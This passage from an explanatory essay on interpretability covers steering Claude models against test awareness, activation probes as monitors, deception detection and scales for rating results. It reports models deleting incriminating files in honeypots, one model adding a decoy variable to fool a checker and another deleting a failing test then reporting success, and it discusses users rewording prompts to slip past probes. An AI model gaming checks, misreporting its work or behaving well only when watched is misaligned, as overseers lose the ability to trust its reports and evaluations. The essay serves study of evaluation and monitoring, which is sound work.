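| 36% (half the improvement) | 311 | 26 |
| 41.5% (three-quarters of the improvement) | 1,275 | 107 |

With two groups of six, the researchers could rule out that the concepts explain the whole gain only if the concepts actually explained almost none of it. Something like the middle row seems a more sensible target, but even that is optimistic because it treats a player's 12 answers as independent. If answers by the same player have a correlation of just 0.05, the required number of players rises by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55, to about 40 per group. Differences between concepts would raise it further.

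A different design needs fewer people. Half of the players study concepts A, B and C, the other half study D, E and F, and everyone is tested on all six. Each player acts as their own control, and swapping the concepts between the halves cancels out differences in difficulty. About 26 players in total could supply the 311 answers of each kind, if the difference between studied and unstudied concepts were as large as in the middle row. This design separates learning a concept from getting used to the puzzles, which should help equally on all six. It could underestimate the benefit, though, because studying A might also help with D, just as the prototypes made the student network better at random positions too. It also doesn't show whether simpler ways of choosing positions teach as much, so it would complement the first experiment rather than replace it.

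There are too few world champions for most of this. With only four, each would have to solve about 78 puzzles on studied concepts and 78 on unstudied ones. At the original pace of 12 puzzles in two hours, that is 26 hours of testing per person, and the result would apply only to those four. Researchers could recruit weaker grandmasters instead, but Schut and colleagues chose champions because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could absorb these ideas. If weaker grandmasters learned nothing, the concepts might be useless or just too advanced for them. It would be more informative if weaker players did learn, and learned more than a control group given equally surprising puzzles.

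## Suppressing test awareness and monitoring with probes in working AI systems

AI companies also work with activations in the models they sell, where the relevant baseline is whatever else the company could do. Anthropic has steered several of its Claude models to find out whether they behave well only because they recognise a test. Other researchers train probes to detect risky conversations as they happen. People disagree about whether either use counts as interpretability, because the tools are so simple.

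### A perfect score on a misbehaviour test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 "honeypots", invented situations that give a model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the model, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while the older Sonnet 4 did so in about 11%. But in more than 80% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that examined the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates.

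Anthropic's researchers first tried a method that needs only the output scores of two models. For each possible next token, they subtracted Sonnet 4's score from Sonnet 4.5's and added the difference to Sonnet 4.5's score. If "test" scores 3 in Sonnet 4.5 and 1 in Sonnet 4, its amplified score is 3 + (3 − 1) = 5. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned them. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 is more inclined than Sonnet 4 to suspect a test, but not that this inclination causes the good behaviour.

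### Steering away from test awareness

To examine the cause, the researchers chose 14 directions in Sonnet 4.5's activations that seemed related to test awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one, they took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

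Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Its effect on behaviour varied with the direction and the test:

| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Highest misbehaviour, steered | Misbehaviour of Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
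| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Most directions raised misbehaviour on the honeypots to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero.

In one honeypot, company emails reveal that the model has been sharing the firm's techniques with students. A compliance scan is due, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses, and in this scenario it does so without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered against a direction that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. It wrote nothing about whether it should delete them, which is unusual when a model misbehaves in these scenarios. Anthropic therefore considers it possible that steering had merely damaged the model's reasoning.

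### What the random vectors rule out

As a control, the researchers steered against ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour. If steering at that strength caused misbehaviour on 1% of prompts regardless of the feature, testing ten features on 100 prompts each should have produced about ten cases. So the misbehaviour probably depended on what the chosen features represented.

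The random-feature control is less suitable for the prompt-pair directions. Anthropic scaled these directions separately and did not give them all the same length, so some may have pushed the model harder than the random features did. It also adjusted their strengths by hand to get the largest observable effects without making the output incoherent. If misbehaviour was one of those effects, this would have inflated the reported rates. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to tune only for suppressing awareness, without considering the misbehaviour rate.

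A direction might also combine test awareness with something else. If one direction represents suspicion of a test and another represents ethical conduct, the researchers might accidentally have found the average of the two. Steering against that average would make the model both less suspicious and less ethical, even if suspicion had no influence on its ethics. A comparison with random vectors can't detect this. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

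The unsteered model provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to the honeypots from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved often enough for a comparison. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the activity of four features related to test awareness predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Test awareness may therefore affect behaviour without steering, but these features explain only a small part of the variation.

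### DeepMind's reading

DeepMind opens its case for practical interpretability with this experiment. It says the tests had come to measure test awareness instead of alignment, and that interpretability researchers fixed them and found a misbehaviour rate of roughly 8%.

The results support a somewhat weaker conclusion. The 8% comes from the most effective directions on one of three sets of prompts, so it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. It is also below Sonnet 4's rate. Steering affected the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 more strongly, in some cases raising its rate above Sonnet 4's, so later training had probably improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. DeepMind also describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test, but Anthropic points out that suspecting a test might simply remind the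 model of its principles, with no strategy involved.

The case for the lesson about methods is stronger. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda dismissed the field's long effort at near-complete reverse engineering as useless for this problem. He said the method that worked was subtracting the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts. DeepMind adds that sparse autoencoders did not beat this method despite years of investment.

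The autoencoders did contribute something. In longer simulated conversations, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of misbehaviour. One was the autoencoder feature "Fake or suspicious content", which the researchers found by checking which features became more active on misbehaviour tests during training, without having to guess what to look for. The other was the difference between the "fictional" and "real" prompts, which requires only two sentences and a subtraction. The experiment can't rank the two tools precisely because the strengths were not matched, but a company with little time could reasonably start with the subtraction.

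Anthropic's random vectors are a control, but the steering experiment has no baseline. An obvious baseline would be telling the model in the prompt that the situation is real. DeepMind says it can't think of a method it would expect to work better than steering. One of its reasons is that models can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of making tests more realistic. This is an informed opinion, but nobody has confirmed it with a comparison.

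More realistic tests still show some promise. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the UK AI Security Institute built a test environment whose coding sessions models struggled to tell from real ones, at least on harmless tasks. A company can also change the training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Sonnet 4.5's training included prompts that resembled honeypots, and that Anthropic left these out for Opus 4.5. In the Institute's tests without written reasoning, mentions of testing fell from 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7% for an early version of Opus 4.5. But Hua reports that the two models mentioned tests about equally often in Anthropic's own evaluations. The early Opus 4.5 was also slightly better at recognising a test when the Institute asked it directly.

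### Repeats on newer models

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on several later models. Most of the evidence comes from automated audits, in which another model takes the target through many scenarios and a judge scores the target's behaviour.

| Model | Directions removed | Effect on misbehaviour in audits | Effect of random or unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | prompt pairs and autoencoder features | modest increase | similar but weaker |
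| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | four from prompt pairs | moderate increase for one of the four | much smaller |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | three from prompt pairs | moderate increase | smaller or not significant |

Steering with random features also raised Opus 4.5's misbehaviour scores, so Anthropic attributes part of the change to the disturbance that any steering causes. A judge's average score can rise a little whenever a model becomes slightly confused, whereas deleting incriminating files is all-or-nothing. This may be why random features had an effect here but none on Sonnet 4.5's honeypots. On some other tests, suppressing test awareness made Opus 4.5 behave better. Hua suspects that training made the model less reliant on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave.

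Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes a better control. The researchers built the unrelated vectors from pairs of sentences too, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving, and normalised their strength in the same way as for the test-awareness vectors. Removing the contrast between testing and conversation still had a much larger effect than removing these. The steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than the ordinary Opus 4.5 but less than the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from complying with harmful instructions from users or the system prompt. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

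Anthropic offers two interpretations. The first is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests. The second is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so the same suspicion would arise when a real criminal made the request. In that case, steering removes a safeguard that would still operate after release, and the steered model looks more willing to help with misuse than the released model would be.

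Steering can also fail by leaving some of the test awareness in place. Hua would have liked Anthropic to steer at more layers until Opus 4.5 no longer mentioned tests at all. A commenter replied that this might suppress the mentions without removing the awareness. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an activation oracle to examine unspoken awareness in the blackmail scenario. Steering substantially reduced this awareness, but it remained fairly common.

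It is hard to tell how common test awareness is, because the researchers counted a transcript as aware if the oracle's output suggested awareness on any of 50 tokens. If the oracle had a 2% false positive rate on each token, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of transcripts that contained no awareness. The drop in the measured rate after steering is better evidence than the rate itself, since these false positives should affect the measurements both before and after steering.

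For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an automated pipeline to write the prompt pairs. Steering again mainly increased cooperation with misuse, though the steered model still misbehaved less than ordinary Opus 4.6. One of the three directions came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when someone is watching. Because that contrast involves conduct, Anthropic's earlier reason for doubting that a direction mixes awareness with ethics is weaker here. When Anthropic applied the same three directions to Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception was slightly larger than before but still modest.

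The repeated experiments make it fairly likely that test awareness improves the scores of several Claude models, mostly by making them less willing to help with misuse. The experiments don't yield a corrected score, because nobody knows how much awareness remains after steering, or how much of what steering removes would have been present in real use.

### Probes as monitors

Steering helped Anthropic interpret tests before release. Once a model is in use, a company also has to notice dangerous conversations among millions of ordinary ones. Having a second language model read them all is expensive. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by McKenzie and colleagues, studies a cheaper approach, in which a probe reuses the activations the model has already computed to answer the user. This requires almost no extra computation.

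McKenzie and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and produces 8,192 numbers per token at a given layer. A linear probe multiplies each number once, so it needs 8,192 multiplications per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. The probe therefore needs about a millionth of the computation, provided that the company is running the probed model anyway. An outside inspector who had to run a 70-billion-parameter model just to obtain its activations would save no computation.

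A probe must also combine thousands of token scores into one score for the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues compare several ways of doing this, and an invented example shows why the choice of method matters. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens. Twenty consecutive tokens concern something dangerous and score 5 each, and the rest score −3 each. The probe converts its final score s into a probability with 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

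- The average score is (20 × 5 − 980 × 3) / 1,000 = −2.84, which gives a probability of 5.5%. The harmless text has drowned out the dangerous passage.
- The maximum is 5, which gives 99.3%. But a harmless conversation with one stray token that scores 5 would get the same result.
- The highest average over any 20 consecutive tokens is also 5 for the dangerous conversation. For the harmless one it is (5 − 19 × 3) / 20 = −2.6, or 6.9%.

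The paper calls the last method "Max of Rolling Means" and reports no known earlier use of it in probes. The paper also tests the attention probe from Kantamneni and colleagues, which learns how much weight to give each token.

Even a very accurate probe may raise too many false alarms to act on directly. The linear probe in DeepMind's study of harmful intent had an AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, so on average 0.1% of harmless prompts scored higher than a given harmful one. If a company handled a million conversations a day and 1,000 were harmful, a probe with the same AUC would on average rank about 999 harmless conversations above a given harmful one. Blocking everything above that point would block roughly as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, so it makes sense to check the probe's selections with a more careful method.

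### A comparison at equal cost

McKenzie and colleagues combine cheap probes with more expensive monitors for this reason. To see what a probe adds, one should compare ways of spending the same budget. Suppose the company with a million conversations can afford to have a strong monitor read 100,000 of them. The strong monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A weaker monitor costs a tenth as much, catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. The probe places 95% of harmful conversations among its 100,000 highest scores. (All these rates are invented.)

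| Use of the budget | Harmful conversations caught, out of 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor reads a random tenth | 90 | 999 |
| Weaker monitor reads everything | 700 | 19,980 |
| Probe reads everything, strong monitor reads the top tenth | 855 | about 990 |

Combining the probe with the strong monitor works best. The combination would catch more harmful conversations than the weaker monitor if the probe placed more than 78% of them in its top tenth, since 0.78 × 0.9 is about 0.70. The false alarm estimate is probably too low, however, because harmless conversations that score high on the probe are likely to score high on the strong monitor too.

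The table omits the probe's strongest alternative, a tiny language model that does the same screening. If it cost a hundredth as much as the strong monitor, screening everything would use 10% of the budget, and the strong monitor could still read 90,000 conversations. Using the probe instead would let the strong monitor read only 10,000 more. If the tiny model were noticeably better at choosing what to pass on, it would be the better choice. Almost all the money in a two-stage system goes on the second stage, so even a million-to-one cost ratio matters little once the first stage is cheap enough.

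How well a probe works when users try to evade it matters more than exactly how much it costs to run. If a user finds wording that the probe scores as harmless, the prompt will never be passed to the strong monitor. A company would therefore want to test the whole system against people trying to evade it, as well as on a fixed set of prompts. It also has practical reasons to keep the system simple. DeepMind observes that every layer of complexity in a production system adds settings, code and places for bugs, and it lists cheap, effective monitors among the main uses of model internals.

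### Detecting deception from activations or from text

Harmful requests are usually recognizable from the text, but deception may not be. A deception probe is trained on activations from honest and dishonest statements, and its natural baseline is a language model that reads the same transcript without the activations. The comparison depends heavily on which examples are used. DeepMind warns that a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Anyone reading the text would also catch those admissions.

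The text contains no evidence of dishonesty only if the same words are honest in some cases and dishonest in others. Suppose a model reports that all its tests passed. In half of the cases this is true, and in the other half the model is lying. A reader who sees only the report will be right half the time, so if a probe reliably does better, it must be using information in the activations. The probe loses this advantage if the reader can see the whole session, including the failed tests.

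If researchers label statements as lies by reading the transcripts, a language model that reads the same transcripts has all the evidence they had. A probe might match that model's accuracy with less compute, but it has little room to exceed it. To show that a probe detects something the text doesn't reveal, researchers need labels from another source, such as a secret they planted in the model being probed. DeepMind suggests studying natural cases, for example by asking models about tests they have faked. It adds that researchers would first have to establish that such a case is deception, and that waiting for better examples would be reasonable.

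Two natural cases come from Mythos Preview. In the first, the model used macros despite instructions forbidding them, and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. Anthropic examined the activations with an activation verbaliser, a tool that puts them into words, much like an activation oracle. The verbaliser's output described the variable as a trick to mislead an automatic checker, although the model had written nothing of the sort. In the second case, the model was supposed to fix failing tests without modifying the test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's output referred to a possible penalty for deleting tests.

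A careful reader would have caught both deceptions, since the macros are visible in the script and the deletion is visible in the session record. The activations added a possible motive, which would help someone trying to prevent such behaviour. But Anthropic did not test whether the supposed reasoning about a grader influenced what the model did.

Unspoken test awareness is a better candidate for something only activations can reveal. Anthropic applied the verbaliser to audits of Mythos Preview, excluding those whose set-up mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the text. Another 9.4% were unclear. In one scenario, a bank customer's remarks hinted at suicidal thoughts, and the model responded as if to a person in distress, but the verbaliser's output described a safety test.

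As a control, Anthropic ran the verbaliser on about 2,700 turns from its own staff's use of the model for programming. It found unspoken test awareness in seven of them, or about 0.3%, so it doesn't find test awareness everywhere. It might still label a scenario artificial based on the words it reconstructs, the same text inversion problem that affected activation oracles. A language model given only the transcripts might also rate the audits as suspicious and the programming sessions as genuine, so the verbaliser should be compared with that baseline.

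Anthropic also built a simple probe for test awareness, using prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that didn't. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. The weak agreement doesn't show which of them was wrong, since nobody has a set of correct answers for unspoken awareness. Anthropic says the newer Mythos 5 has significant rates of test awareness and doesn't always put that awareness into words.

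### Interpretability or its baseline

Whether these results are successes for interpretability depends on how the word is defined. DeepMind sorts methods by whether they use a model's internals and by whether their purpose is to understand or explain the model. Mechanistic interpretability uses the internals for that purpose. Reading a model's written reasoning to learn why it did something is black-box interpretability. DeepMind puts the Sonnet 4.5 steering under "model internals", its name for using the internals for anything other than understanding. A probe that flags dangerous requests belongs there too.

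On this view, probes and difference vectors are baselines for interpretability, and their success is not evidence that understanding a network is useful. Their success may even count against the more ambitious methods, because a company that can steer a model with two sentences or monitor it with one set of weights has less need for those methods. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* makes a similar distinction.

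The other answer is that reading or changing a network's internals is enough to count as interpretability. People who study activations developed these tools, and someone with access only to inputs and outputs could not use them. On this view, the proper baselines are prompts, more realistic tests and monitors that read text, and a probe that outperforms a language-model monitor with the same compute is a success for interpretability. DeepMind considers the terminology unimportant. It doesn't call the Sonnet 4.5 project interpretability, but it thinks interpretability researchers were the right people to do it.

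The broad answer suits the Sonnet 4.5 experiment better than the monitors. Anthropic changed the model's activations to learn why its misbehaviour rate had fallen to zero, and did not release the steered model. It concluded that the good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. This explains the model's behaviour, so the experiment arguably meets even DeepMind's definition of mechanistic interpretability, although nobody worked out the mechanism. The company needs a monitor only to flag conversations, so if a text classifier flagged the same ones at the same cost, it could replace the probe with no loss.

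## Scales for rating interpretability results

The cases so far are hard to rank. Nanda and colleagues explained almost everything a small network does when it adds, but people did not need a new method of addition. Schut and colleagues may have taught four grandmasters something new about chess, but their study had no control group. Several researchers have proposed scales for sorting such results, but the scales often give different ratings because they measure different things.

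### Casper's five tiers

In October 2024 Stephen Casper, who thought so highly of the chess study, described five tiers of rigour for interpretability work aimed at safety:

1. **Pontification.** Researchers claim to have interpreted a model by definition, or they look at some results and assert a hypothesis. Casper considers this a necessary part of science but not good science by itself.
2. **Basic science.** Researchers use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction comes true.
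3. **Streetlight or toy demonstrations.** Researchers use interpretability for a useful type of task, but on a toy problem, hand-picked examples or a problem that suits the method.
4. **Useful engineering.** Researchers show convincingly that an interpretability tool does a useful task better than other machine-learning techniques.
5. **Net safety benefit.** The tool also does more to reduce the risks of AI than to make AI more capable. Casper thought no work had got this far. Unless some did, he wrote, mechanistic interpretability would have been at best a waste from the standpoint of safety.

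The word "streetlight" comes from an old joke about a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Casper's example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic briefly offered to the public in 2024. Anthropic had found a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. Casper found this impressive, but Anthropic had chosen the edit to suit a feature it already had. A harder test would be to choose a desired edit first and then check whether the autoencoder has the right features for it. Casper wished Anthropic had tried to make the model unlearn something instead.

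He placed refusal steering high in the same tier. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had found a direction in chat models' activations that controls whether they refuse a request. Another team used this direction when training models to resist attacks, but did not outperform an existing method. In his view, SHIFT was also a toy demonstration, because it removed a known gender bias from a small model. He still thought it could influence the field for the better. It needed no labels that separated gender from profession, and it resembled real debugging, where testers may not know in advance what is wrong.

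Representation fine-tuning was a borderline case. This method adapts a model by training small changes to its activations instead of its weights, and it grew out of experiments that swap activations between inputs. Christopher Potts, one of its inventors, argued to Casper that it counted as useful engineering. Casper was not convinced, because interpretability had provided general inspiration but no specific insight into a mechanism. The chess study was the only result that made it into that tier, and it barely qualified.

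Casper's ranking reflects more than rigour. He ranked the chess study above SHIFT because of what the study had accomplished. At the time, SHIFT had clearly beaten a baseline, while the chess study lacked the comparison with other methods that his own definition of useful engineering requires.

The scale combines the questions of whether a claim is true, whether it is useful and whether its use is good. A result ranks higher as it meets these criteria in that order, although the answers can vary independently. By Casper's definitions, the explanation of modular addition is basic science, and more proof could not raise its rank. It therefore ranks below the chess study, whose result depends heavily on one of four players. The scale also has no obvious place for a realistic test in which an interpretability method does worse than a baseline, as when DeepMind's sparse autoencoders did worse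 than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent.

Casper's order makes sense for someone deciding which safety research to fund, since a true but useless fact does little for safety. But it misleads readers who use it to judge how much to believe a result. The top tier is an especially poor measure of evidence because it depends on what people do with a tool after the research is finished. Casper expects interpretability to favour defenders, since removing a capability is probably easier than adding one, but he has little confidence that AI companies will use it only for good. Refusal steering, for example, helps researchers study a safeguard but also helps anyone with an open model remove it.

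### Scales that ask one question at a time

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed an older classification in 2017, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They sort evaluations by who does which task:

- In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task, such as diagnosing patients with the help of a model's explanations.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's answer from its explanation.
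- In a functionally grounded evaluation, no people take part, and a formal measure stands in for how well they would understand the explanation.

The chess study is application-grounded because champions solved chess puzzles, while the automated scores for sparse autoencoder features are functionally grounded. The classification describes how realistic a test is, but not how well the researchers controlled it, so an application-grounded study without a control group may be weaker evidence than a functionally grounded one with good controls.

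In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues rate work on concreteness and validation. Concreteness runs from a vague remark that findings could inform safety work to exact instructions. Validation runs from untested ideas to tested benefits outside interpretability. A precise proposal that nobody has tested scores high on concreteness and low on validation. Early studies of circuits score low on both, although the paper describes such exploratory work as essential.

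Representation fine-tuning and the chess study score high on both dimensions. Orgad and colleagues, like Casper, describe representation fine-tuning as inspired by interpretability findings. They disagree with Casper about how much credit an inspiration deserves, and better measurements of the method's performance would not settle that. The high rating for the chess study is harder to defend. Orgad and colleagues count an action only if people would not have taken it without the insight, and the chess study can't show this without a control group.

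Neither dimension measures whether an explanation is true. *Verdicts*, an unsigned proposal from the Mechanistic Validity project, measures only that. It borrows from medicine, where reviewers grade the evidence for a treatment in a few named steps, and sets a minimum package of evidence for each of five tiers:

| Tier | Main evidence required | Example in *Verdicts* |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim and at least one measurement | Probe results without an intervention |
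| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting random components does | Most published circuits |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour by itself, and disrupting it affects other behaviours much less | A GPT-2 circuit that compares numbers |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
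| Validated within scope | The account covers every component, and a new numerical prediction comes true | Modular addition |

Two further verdicts are separate from the ranked scale. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits a rival account equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts the claim.

A claim has to meet all the requirements of a tier to enter it, so its weakest kind of evidence determines its tier. Suppose a claim qualifies for tier 5, the highest, on three kinds of evidence and tier 4 on another, but its measurements are so unreliable that they qualify only for tier 1. The average is (5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 4, but the claim stays in tier 1. This rule seems right for measurement, because an experiment with unreliable measurements can't support much.

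New evidence can also lower a claim's position. One well-known circuit lets GPT-2 complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test whether the circuit is sufficient, researchers switch off the rest of the model by replacing its activations. According to *Verdicts*, later work showed that the circuit's score fell below 0.50 when the replacements were activations from other inputs instead of averages. The same circuit can therefore pass or fail depending on a technical choice that a reader could easily overlook.

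The modular addition result is at the top of this scale but only one step from the bottom of Casper's. The top rating is too generous. *Verdicts* describes the network's algorithm as explaining every weight matrix, but researchers still dispute how such networks combine their two inputs. By the project's own rules, the claims about waves and frequencies may deserve a high tier, but the original account of the combining step should count as underdetermined.

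### Gao's standard of faithfulness

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks the field should still try to understand networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares this to using a debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program. Print statements give a few clues at a time, while a debugger can quickly reveal that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

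He wants researchers to judge explanations by how faithfully they describe the network, and suggests two ways to measure this. One is to write down when each feature should be active, predict its activity from that description, and replace the model's real activations with the predictions. If the descriptions are accurate, the model should perform as well as before. This test is much stricter than the usual automated score for a feature, which checks the predictions without running the model on them.

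The other idea is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their explanation implies this should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation has left something out.

Gao says the strictest tests the field can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. An explanation can score low without every part of it being bad. If it preserves 90% of the performance at each of a model's 30 layers and the losses multiply, only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, is left. Gao's claim is presumably about language models. The explanation of the addition network comes close to passing the first test, since formulas could replace most of the network's neurons.

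Researchers have made progress on the weaker tests. The GPT-2 circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also use a stricter ablation, setting everything outside the circuit to its average over general text instead of over the task's own prompts. If every prompt contains two names, an average over those prompts may still carry information that a name is likely. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is harder because the team trains new models to have simple circuits, whereas GPT-2 already existed.

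One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible. Being certain of any answer about a network would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that invalidates it, and networks have too much detail for anyone to do this. The commenter used to hope that approximate arguments would be enough. But when researchers remove a component, other parts of the network often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the component was doing.

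Even if full understanding is out of reach, strict tests can show how far an explanation falls short of it. But if every current result scores zero on a test, researchers can't use it to choose between two of them, so they need the weaker tests as well.

### Rating a new result

A July 2026 study from Anthropic shows how much the choice of scale matters. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues claimed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small part of a model's activations holds what it can report and reason with. They compare this part to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

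Their tool is the Jacobian lens, which Szablewski and colleagues also tried on model organisms. The researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix J. For an activation h,

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

where "norm" rescales the result and W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. Each word corresponds to a direction in the activations. The researchers use up to about 25 of these directions to approximate an activation, and call the result its J-space component. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

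In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 similar questions.

Perhaps any direction related to spiders would have had this effect. To check, the researchers found directions for the unspoken concepts without using the lens and split each into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component made up only about 10–15% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

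| Part swapped | Answer changed as predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| J-space component | 61 |
| The rest | 28 |
| The rest, with the J-space component held at its original value | 6 |

This is a good control because it compares two parts of the same concept. The last row suggests that even the rest worked mostly through the J-space.

The swaps were also selective. When the researchers swapped Spanish for French while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked.

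Other results were less consistent. The researchers tested whether one swap would change the answers to many questions about the same thing. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens has the wrong directions for them. Both explanations are reasonable, but the second makes the theory harder to refute, because errors in the lens could always explain a critic's failed swap.

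The researchers compared the Jacobian lens with two baselines, the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. They tested all three on six sets of prompts with a known hidden step. The Jacobian lens was best at finding the step on every set, though it was only modestly ahead of the logit lens on two of them.

They also applied the lens to the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained with the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared regularly among the top 25, even on unrelated prompts such as simple multiplication. Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a model without the hidden objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the trained model. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have had to pick them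 out from words like "chat" and "bot".

Gurnee and colleagues used their theory to design a training method. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on what it should do, and trained it only on reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, it summarised work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 is a full admission. Removing ethics-related directions raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25, so those directions seem to account for most of the improvement.

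The explanation is weaker for a second test, in which the system prompt gave the model a deceptive role. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so by this measure the directions account for only about a quarter of the improvement.

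On a reasonable reading of each scale, these experiments earn the following ratings:

| Scale | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | Basic science for the workspace; streetlight demonstration for the hidden objective | Predictions came true, but the researchers knew the objective |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Functionally grounded | The main tests compare readings and outputs with known answers, without human subjects |
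| Orgad and colleagues | High concreteness, fairly high validation | The training method is specific and made answers more honest |
| *Verdicts* | Causally suggestive | The swaps leave the rest of the network running |
| Gao | Probably close to zero | The J-space leaves at least 90% of the variation in activations unexplained |

The actionability rating is based on the training method. The dishonesty scores compare the model before and after training, so they show that the method works. A developer would also want to know whether it works better than training directly on honest answers. If it doesn't, the workspace theory might deserve less credit, but the developer would still have a concrete, tested action to take.

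The *Verdicts* rating seems too low for the claim about unspoken reasoning steps. To reach the next tier, a mechanism has to reproduce the behaviour with everything else switched off. That makes sense for a circuit that supposedly does a whole task by itself, but a workspace is supposed to pass information to other parts of the network, so it couldn't answer a question about spiders without them. The control that separates the two parts of a concept is a better test of this claim, and its result was strong.

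The low score on Gao's standard is fair if the J-space is meant to explain the whole model, but Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it does. They report that much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space, and that the model can still continue a text fluently when they suppress it. For the narrower claim about unspoken steps, the unexplained 90% matters less than whether those steps pass through the other 10%.

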